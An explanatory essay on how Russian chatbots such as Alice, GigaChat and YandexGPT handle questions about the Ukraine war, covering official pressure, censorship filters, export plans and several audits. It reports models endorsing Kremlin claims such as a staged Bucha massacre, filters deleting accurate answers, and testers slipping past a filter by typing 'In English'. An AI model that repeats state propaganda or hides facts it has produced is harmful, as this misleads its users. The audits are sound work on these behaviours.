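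Later that month Valery Fadeyev, who heads the presidential Human Rights Council, raised a similar complaint at a forum in St Petersburg. Neither Alice nor Marusia, an assistant from the social network VKontakte, would say who Donbas belongs to or what happened in Bucha, the town near Kyiv where Russian forces killed civilians in early 2022. "Why do our new tools hesitate to answer?" Fadeyev asked. He had expected harsh propaganda from ChatGPT but found that it gave each side's opinion in turn, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions*.

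It is unclear what answer Fadeyev wanted. He seemed pleasantly surprised by ChatGPT's two-sided discussion. But he also said that the matter concerned the nation's attitude to its history, "a fundamental ideological question", in the words of Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia's Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants*. That suggests he would not have been satisfied if Alice had only set out both sides.

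Igor Ashmanov, a member of Fadeyev's council, rejected two-sided answers, at least for the young. He pointed out that companies market these assistants as companions for children. He said there was no sense in telling a child that one source blames the Russians for Bucha while another calls it an American and Ukrainian fake. "The child should have one answer," he said, and he wanted the same for teenagers learning history.

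Alexander Kraynov, Yandex's head of AI development, replied that the company could tolerate mistakes on some subjects but risked criminal prosecution for mistakes on others. He said that avoiding an answer was the best it could do for now, and that if Alice had answered badly, "we would have most likely been banned altogether".

### Values or legal caution?

Kraynov had good reason to worry. On 4 March 2022, eight days after the full-scale invasion began, Putin signed a law against spreading "knowingly false information" about the armed forces, with up to 15 years in prison in the most serious cases. Legislation from the same day also prohibits "discrediting" the armed forces. A first offence brings a fine, and a second within a year can lead to prosecution. Courts have often treated statements that contradict the Defence Ministry's account as false.

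Bucha is one of the riskiest subjects. In December 2022 a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years in prison over a YouTube broadcast about the killings there. Criminal liability in Russia falls on individuals, so Yandex's staff could face prison, and the company could be fined or have its service blocked. It is unclear how a court would apply the word "knowingly" to a sentence that no person wrote. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, especially since a language model can word its answer differently each time and its maker cannot check every version in advance.

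The evidence from 2024 points to legal caution more than to values. Kraynov gave the law as his reason, and the silence annoyed the officials whose values it might have expressed. Alice also refused questions with harmless or even patriotic answers, such as the date of an American law on seizing Russian assets, which Moscow likes to publicise. A company might well block that question to keep its chatbot away from anything near the war, but would hardly do so to promote the official view.

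Legal caution alone may not explain Alice's refusals, since repeating the Defence Ministry's version of events would have been legally safer still. Kraynov's use of "for now" suggests one explanation, that Yandex did not yet trust its model to get such answers right every time, whereas a canned refusal is always the same. Yandex may also have been reluctant to put propaganda into a popular product, but Kraynov did not say so.

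Refusing to answer has political effects whatever the motive, because a Russian who asks Alice about Bucha and gets no answer learns nothing that contradicts the government. A few questions from irritated officials are also weak evidence of how the models behave in general, which takes systematic tests to establish.

### Values as security policy

Some critics think the language of values is really about security. Anna Varfolomeeva, an analyst of Russian information operations, makes this case in Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and "Traditional Values"* (2026). She traces the policy to the 2011–2012 protests over election fraud, when young, well-connected Russians organised through social media. In her account, Putin concluded that Western values had become a way to bring down governments. Russia's 2014 military doctrine then listed information activity that undermines the country's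 "historical, spiritual and patriotic traditions" as a military threat.

Varfolomeeva finds the same idea in several 2023 articles in Military Thought, the Defence Ministry's leading journal, that treat the formation of people's beliefs as a battlefield. On this view, a foreign chatbot is dangerous because it reaches people as they form their opinions. She also sees a double standard. While officials in Moscow proposed restricting ChatGPT at home, a network linked to the pro-Kremlin military blog Rybar was using it to write posts for audiences abroad, as OpenAI documented.

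Varfolomeeva's account, unlike the decree's list, explains why officials talk about mercy and family but question chatbots about Bucha and Donbas. It also fits Putin's phrase about the sovereignty of "our thinking". But articles by military officers do not show that anyone at Sber or Yandex fine-tunes models according to military doctrine, and she accepts that doctrine rarely turns directly into coordinated action. She was also writing in May 2026 about the March draft of the AI law, before the government softened it. Commercial interest also matters, because Sber and Yandex gain customers whenever the state steers users away from foreign rivals.

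### Values for export

Sber makes a different promise abroad. In June 2026 Vedyakhin told Bryanski and Fabrichnaya of Reuters that countries in Latin America, Africa, Asia and Oceania wanted sovereign AI but could not afford to develop it themselves. Russia is marketing its models to governments that worry about privacy and content in Western ones. Vedyakhin said that countries accepting a weaker model at first would get one that "will align with your values".

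The same theme appears in *AI-based solutions are crucial to state, technological, and value sovereignty of country* (2025), a sponsored article in the Qatari newspaper *The Peninsula* about Putin's appearance at that year's AI Journey.

Sber's offer to fit any buyer's values can in principle be consistent with the idea that its own model is supposed to have specifically Russian ones. Putin's 2023 speech called for a "multipolar" technological world, and someone who believes that every nation should have AI with its own values can sell that idea to all of them. Sber could supply a pre-trained model and then fine-tune it on local material for each customer. The values would be those of the government or company that pays for the model, which may differ from those of the people who use it.

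The technical side of the offer is harder to reconcile with what Putin says. If a model passes on the values it learned in training, a buyer in Africa or Asia has as much reason to distrust GigaChat as Putin has to distrust ChatGPT. If local fine-tuning can replace those values, a Russian company could fine-tune a Chinese or American open model, and Russia would not need to pre-train its own to get the values it wants. The study reported by Profile emphasises fine-tuning, which supports the second possibility. Russia would still have other reasons to pre-train, such as security of supply and control over the technology.

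Sber has openly acknowledged aims beyond its customers' independence. In October 2026 it described open models as a tool of influence on the world market, Vedomosti reported. The following month, at a conference also attended by Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, Putin spoke of proving the advantage of Russian values. A foreign government considering Vedyakhin's offer would have to decide which statement better describes what it is buying.

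## How do the models answer questions about the war and other sensitive subjects?

In early 2025, GigaChat and YandexGPT both refused to discuss the invasion of Ukraine when journalists asked about it in Russian. A year later, Yandex's Alice repeated the Kremlin's account of the war in Russian but refused to answer most of the same questions in English. GigaChat 3 answered most sensitive questions when a tester ran its published weights outside Sber's service. Most of the tests are small, and none covers GigaChat 4.

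### Refusals in Russian

The earliest test, *Comparing Chatbots Trained In Different Languages* (Chayka and Sukhov, 2023), put ten questions to ChatGPT and ruGPT-3, an older Sber model, in Russian and English. The questions covered subjects such as the war, the Malaysian airliner shot down over Donbas in 2014 and the Nord Stream explosions. An answer scored one point if it agreed with the government of the model's home country, minus one if it contradicted that government and zero if it was neutral. ChatGPT scored 8 in both languages. ruGPT-3 scored −2 in Russian and −3 in English, and it contradicted the Russian government on the war in both languages. The paper includes the scores but not the answers, so readers cannot check the scoring. Chayka and Sukhov expected Russian models to become more ideological as the technology developed.

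By May 2024, when Medvedev complained about Yandex's chatbot, it was avoiding questions about the war and other sensitive subjects altogether. The independent outlet Holod ran a more methodical test in January 2025, just after DeepSeek released its R1 model, asking YandexGPT and DeepSeek in Russian about subjects that are sensitive in Russia or China. Meduza asked GigaChat similar questions and published some of the answers in *Certain topics are temporarily restricted*.

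| Subject | GigaChat | YandexGPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2022 invasion | Canned refusal | Pointed to web search | Gave Ukraine's view and Russia's |
| Alexei Navalny's death in prison | Canned refusal | Pointed to web search | Answered |
| Russia's political system | Canned refusal | No answer published | "Authoritarian or hybrid" |
| Tiananmen Square, 1989 | Refused twice, answered once | No answer published | Answered |
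| Who Taiwan belongs to | Called its status disputed | No answer published | Called it part of China |

GigaChat gave the same answer, word for word, to questions about the invasion, Navalny and the political system. It said that a language model has no opinions of its own and that discussion of certain topics was "temporarily restricted". After a second question about Navalny, it told the user to try again in an hour.

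GigaChat refused to explain what had happened in "Tiananmen Square in China". But when Meduza asked about a photo of a man facing tanks in "a square in Beijing", GigaChat described how the army had crushed the protests and killed numerous civilians. It then refused to give the number of dead. The model was clearly able to describe the events, and a filter that looks for certain words could produce this pattern of refusals.

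Meduza called the exercise "by no means scientific". It did not give version numbers for the Russian models, and it worded some questions differently from Holod's. For example, Holod asked who had started the war, while Meduza asked GigaChat what had happened on 24 February 2022. Still, the contrast with DeepSeek is clear, at least in Russian. DeepSeek had its own forbidden subjects, though, and refused to discuss Tiananmen in Chinese, English and three other languages.

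### Hard and soft censorship

In April 2025, Noels, Bied and colleagues at Ghent University counted refusals on a much larger scale. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* analysed how 14 models responded to the request "Tell me about [person]" for 2,371 political figures, in whichever of the United Nations' six official languages each model supported. The Russian models were GigaChat Max Preview and YandexGPT 4 Lite.

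The study defines "hard censorship" as an open refusal and divides refusals into three types: error messages from the service, canned refusals, and generated refusals, in which the model declines in its own words. The researchers identified canned refusals by finding the same text in reply to many different questions, and used another language model to detect generated ones. They assume that errors and canned refusals come from a filter, and generated refusals from fine-tuning.

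"Soft censorship" means leaving out something important, such as accusations of genocide from a description of Stalin. The researchers had a Google model look for good or bad conduct in each description, using lists of human rights, UN development goals and international crimes. They counted an accusation or achievement missing from a model's answer as soft censorship if at least 80% of the models mentioned it. They used the word "censorship" loosely, because they usually could not tell whether an omission or refusal was deliberate.

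Only 3.3% of the 156,486 answers were refusals. But GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian, and most often when asked about people born in Russia. No other model showed such a clear tendency to refuse in its home language. Noels and colleagues suggest that the Russian companies tailored their restrictions to a domestic audience.

Almost all the canned refusals came from the two Russian models. YandexGPT also generated more refusals than most models, so Yandex may have used both a filter and fine-tuning. But some generated refusals only meant that a model did not recognise the person. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the former American president's son, YandexGPT pointed to web search in nearly the same words that Holod had received when it asked about the war.

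The results on soft censorship are less clear. YandexGPT left out more than most models, but so did the American model Claude. Both gave short answers (YandexGPT's were on average about half as long as GigaChat's), and the study did not adjust for length. The 80% standard was also based on a mostly Western group of models, which may exaggerate omissions by non-Western models.

The researchers asked only about people, not about the war. Readers can easily miss this when an account cites the study alongside tests about Bucha, as *Censored AI* does. That article, by the Lithuanian civil-resistance group Res Publica, also says YandexGPT refused 27% of questions in Russian and far fewer in foreign languages. It gives no source for the percentage and, in its claim about foreign languages, overlooks the study's finding that YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish.

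### The Bucha answer

In January 2026 the research project Policy Genome published an EU-funded audit of how AI models answer questions about the war. In *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, the project's founder, Samokhodskyi (2026), reports that he put seven questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Alice in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The questions concerned common Russian claims, such as that Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre or hosted secret American bioweapons laboratories. Two evaluators scored the 126 answers, according to Res Publica. The audit did not include GigaChat, and Samokhodskyi does not say in his article which version of Alice he tested.

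Asked seven questions in Russian, Alice endorsed the Kremlin's claims in six of its answers (86%) and refused none of the questions. Asked the same questions in English, it refused to answer six. With only one answer per question in each language, a single different answer would move either result by 14 percentage points, but one or two stray answers could not explain such a large difference between the languages.

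Samokhodskyi's *I tested Russia's AI*, an opinion piece in the Kyiv Independent, reports that Alice's answers in Russian included claims that Ukraine had started the war with Western backing, that the Bucha massacre was staged and that Kyiv had a Nazi government. Nilsson-Julien's *Russia's war in Ukraine*, published by Euronews, reports that in Ukrainian Alice mostly either refused to answer or gave pro-Kremlin answers.

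Samokhodskyi also recorded his screen as he asked Alice in English whether the massacre was staged. Alice first answered, correctly, that there was no evidence that Ukraine had organised the killings and that investigations pointed to Russian troops, according to Res Publica's version of the text. Seconds later, the answer was replaced by a canned refusal saying that there were topics on which Alice might be mistaken and that it was better to stay silent.

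The recording is the best evidence that at least some of Alice's refusals come from a filter. The model wrote an answer, which appeared on the screen before other software removed it. If fine-tuning had taught the model to decline the question, it would probably have declined from the start. Russian-language AI researchers also treat such software as separate from the model. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which presents a benchmark for Russian-language models, has its evaluators record whether a "censor" replaced an answer with standard text before they judge the answer itself.

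Samokhodskyi's conclusion that Alice "knows the truth" and is "programmed to hide it" fairly describes what happened in English, but it does not explain the Russian answers, which called the massacre staged without any filter removing the claim. Yandex may have fine-tuned or instructed the model to give the official account in Russian. The model may also have picked it up from Russian-language text, in training or through web search. Res Publica cites a 2022 study that found Yandex's search engine more likely than Google or Bing to show false claims about American biolabs in Ukraine.

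The audit cannot show which of these explanations is right. Samokhodskyi calls Alice an "information weapon" in his opinion piece, but the project's methodology page, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, describes the aim as evaluating the systems, "not to prove intent or infer causality".

### GigaChat without Sber's service

In one informal test, a researcher ran a preview version of GigaChat 3 from its published weights, without any filter Sber puts around the model. Claude wrote 21 questions on subjects politically sensitive in Russia, such as who started the war, and later analysed the answers. The researcher asked the questions in English and Russian. For comparison, the researcher also put questions about China to Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and both sets to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

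| Model | Country asked about | Pro-government answers in English | Pro-government answers in Russian or Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3 | Russia | 0 of 21 | 3 of 21 |
| GPT-4o | Russia | 1 of 21 | 3 of 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 19 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| GPT-4o | China | 4 of 21 | 9 of 21 |

GigaChat 3 also refused two questions in English and three in Russian. By this count, it was no more pro-Russian in Russian than GPT-4o, and far less favorable to its home government than Qwen was to its own. One person ran the test, and another language model wrote the questions and scored the answers, so the exact numbers are uncertain. But a few doubtful scores are unlikely to explain a gap between 3 and 19.

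Qwen's result shows that a downloaded model can still be censored. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) cites research showing that Chinese models have political censorship in their weights. Alice AI, which Yandex built on Qwen3-235B, may have some of the same slant on China, but none of these tests of Alice covered Chinese politics.

A more careful study, *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025), also found little bias towards Moscow in GigaChat, though it covered older history. The researchers worked mostly at Russian institutions, and one was at Sber's AI division. They gave four models a neutral description of a historical dispute and each country's view of it, then asked which view was correct. The models could also answer that both were right or both wrong. In English, GigaChat-Max chose the American view in 16 of 25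 disputes between the United States and the Soviet Union, such as the Korean War, and the Soviet view in 7. GPT-4o-mini chose the American view in 19. The researchers report that changing the language made little difference.

The large share of English and other foreign text in GigaChat's training data may help explain its preference for the American view, but Salnikov and colleagues did not test this. They also used other language models to write some of the competing views, so one side's case may sometimes have been better written. A model's answers about the Cold War also don't show how it would answer questions about Bucha.

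GigaChat's public service may have refused so often in January 2025 because Sber added a filter, standing instructions or search results that a downloaded copy does not have, or because it ran a differently fine-tuned version of the model. The two tests also used different generations of GigaChat and different questions, so the public service's setup may not explain the whole difference in results.

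Sber can also change its service quickly, as an episode in August 2025 showed. A pro-war blogger asked GigaChat, which was built into the state-backed messaging app Max, for "objective, independent" media in Russian. It recommended Meduza and other outlets that the authorities had labelled "foreign agents" or banned as "undesirable". In one answer, it praised Meduza for its "commitment to providing facts without bias". When asked for bloggers to follow, it listed Navalny and other critics of the war.

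Journalists at The Bell got similar recommendations. A day after they published their findings, GigaChat recommended the state news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti instead. Sber would have had little time to retrain the model, so it more likely changed a filter, the instructions or the sources the chatbot searched. Sber could not have made the same change to copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

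### Has Alice moved to the official line?

Alice seems to have gone from not answering questions about the war to repeating the Kremlin's account, at least in Russian. Both tests included the question of who had started the war. When Holod asked it, YandexGPT suggested a web search. A year later, Alice blamed Ukraine and the West. Yandex had replaced its models in the meantime and may have relaxed its filter once it trusted the new ones, as Kraynov had hinted in 2024 with the words "for now."

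But nobody has repeated the same test on the same Yandex service, and one shared question is weak evidence of a new policy. Policy Genome's other questions were about specific propaganda claims, while Holod asked more open questions about events. The chatbot in the January 2025 test was also identified as YandexGPT rather than Alice, and the two may have had different filters.

A newer test, in English, found responses that fell between silence and candour. On 21 July 2026, staff at Russia Matters, a Harvard website on US-Russian relations, put nine questions to free versions of Alice AI, Claude, DeepSeek, France's Mistral and Ukraine's Lapathoniia. *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026) includes the full answers.

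Alice refused to answer three of the nine questions: who had started the war, who was responsible for starting it and who was responsible for its continuing. When asked whether the conflict was a war or a "special military operation", the Kremlin's term, Alice replied, "It is a war." It added that experts had described Russia's use of force as aggression under international law. It also called the fighting a stalemate and quoted estimates of territory gained that month, which it must have looked up.

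Testers asked Alice in English who had started the war, and it refused to say, replying in Russian. They then typed "In English", and Alice replied, "Russia." A filter could explain this too, because neither the instruction nor the answer mentioned the war.

Alice's English answers were therefore less restricted than Policy Genome's result would suggest, perhaps only because many of the questions were milder. The July test does not show how Alice answered in Russian. Res Publica reports that Alice later came first when RANEPA, a state academy that trains officials, ranked chatbots by how closely their answers matched "national values". This fits a move towards the official line, but the article does not explain how the academy compiled the ranking. On 2 December 2026, however, the Kremlin official Boris Rapoport said the state needed to build its ideology into AI quickly, according to Meduza's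 *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026).

### False balance in Western models

The four Western chatbots in Policy Genome's audit answered 86–95% of the questions correctly and never endorsed Russian propaganda. Samokhodskyi criticizes them for false balance, or "bothsidesism", the presentation of an established fact as a matter of opinion, which he found in 5–19% of cases. If those figures cover all 21 of a model's answers, that is one to four answers per model. For example, when asked who had provoked the conflict, Grok replied that this "depends on one's perspective" and was not "a black-and-white story".

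Samokhodskyi argues that courts and UN investigations have established that Russia is the aggressor, so an answer like Grok's creates doubt where the evidence is clear. He is right that who invaded whom is a matter of fact. But "provoked" is vaguer than "started", and a good answer can report Russia's stated reasons if it makes clear who invaded and whether those reasons justify the invasion. Claude did this in July 2026, when it named Russia as responsible and described the argument about NATO expansion as a minority view. Mistral's answer about why the war continues is easier to criticise, because it assigned Ukraine some responsibility "for resisting".

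The Moscow researchers Baysha and Trofimov examined a single ChatGPT answer and made the opposite complaint, that it favored Ukraine. They and Samokhodskyi disagree mostly about the facts of the war, so no change in a chatbot's tone would satisfy both sides.

Foreign models also answer differently depending on the language, though less sharply than Alice did. DeepSeek gave no pro-Kremlin answers in English or Ukrainian, but two of its seven Russian answers used the Kremlin's terms, such as "coup" for the Maidan revolution. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect in newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which judged 20 statements about the war in 112 languages. Their answers leaned relatively more towards Russia in the official languages of countries where the public views Russia more favourably and the government gives Ukraine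 less support.

Western models also differ from one another. The Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models with 75 questions about Russian propaganda, some neutral and others deliberately manipulative. Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest, while Mistral's finished in the bottom third, behind Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*. Claude's lead is somewhat uncertain because another Claude model scored the answers, although disinformation experts had checked its scoring.
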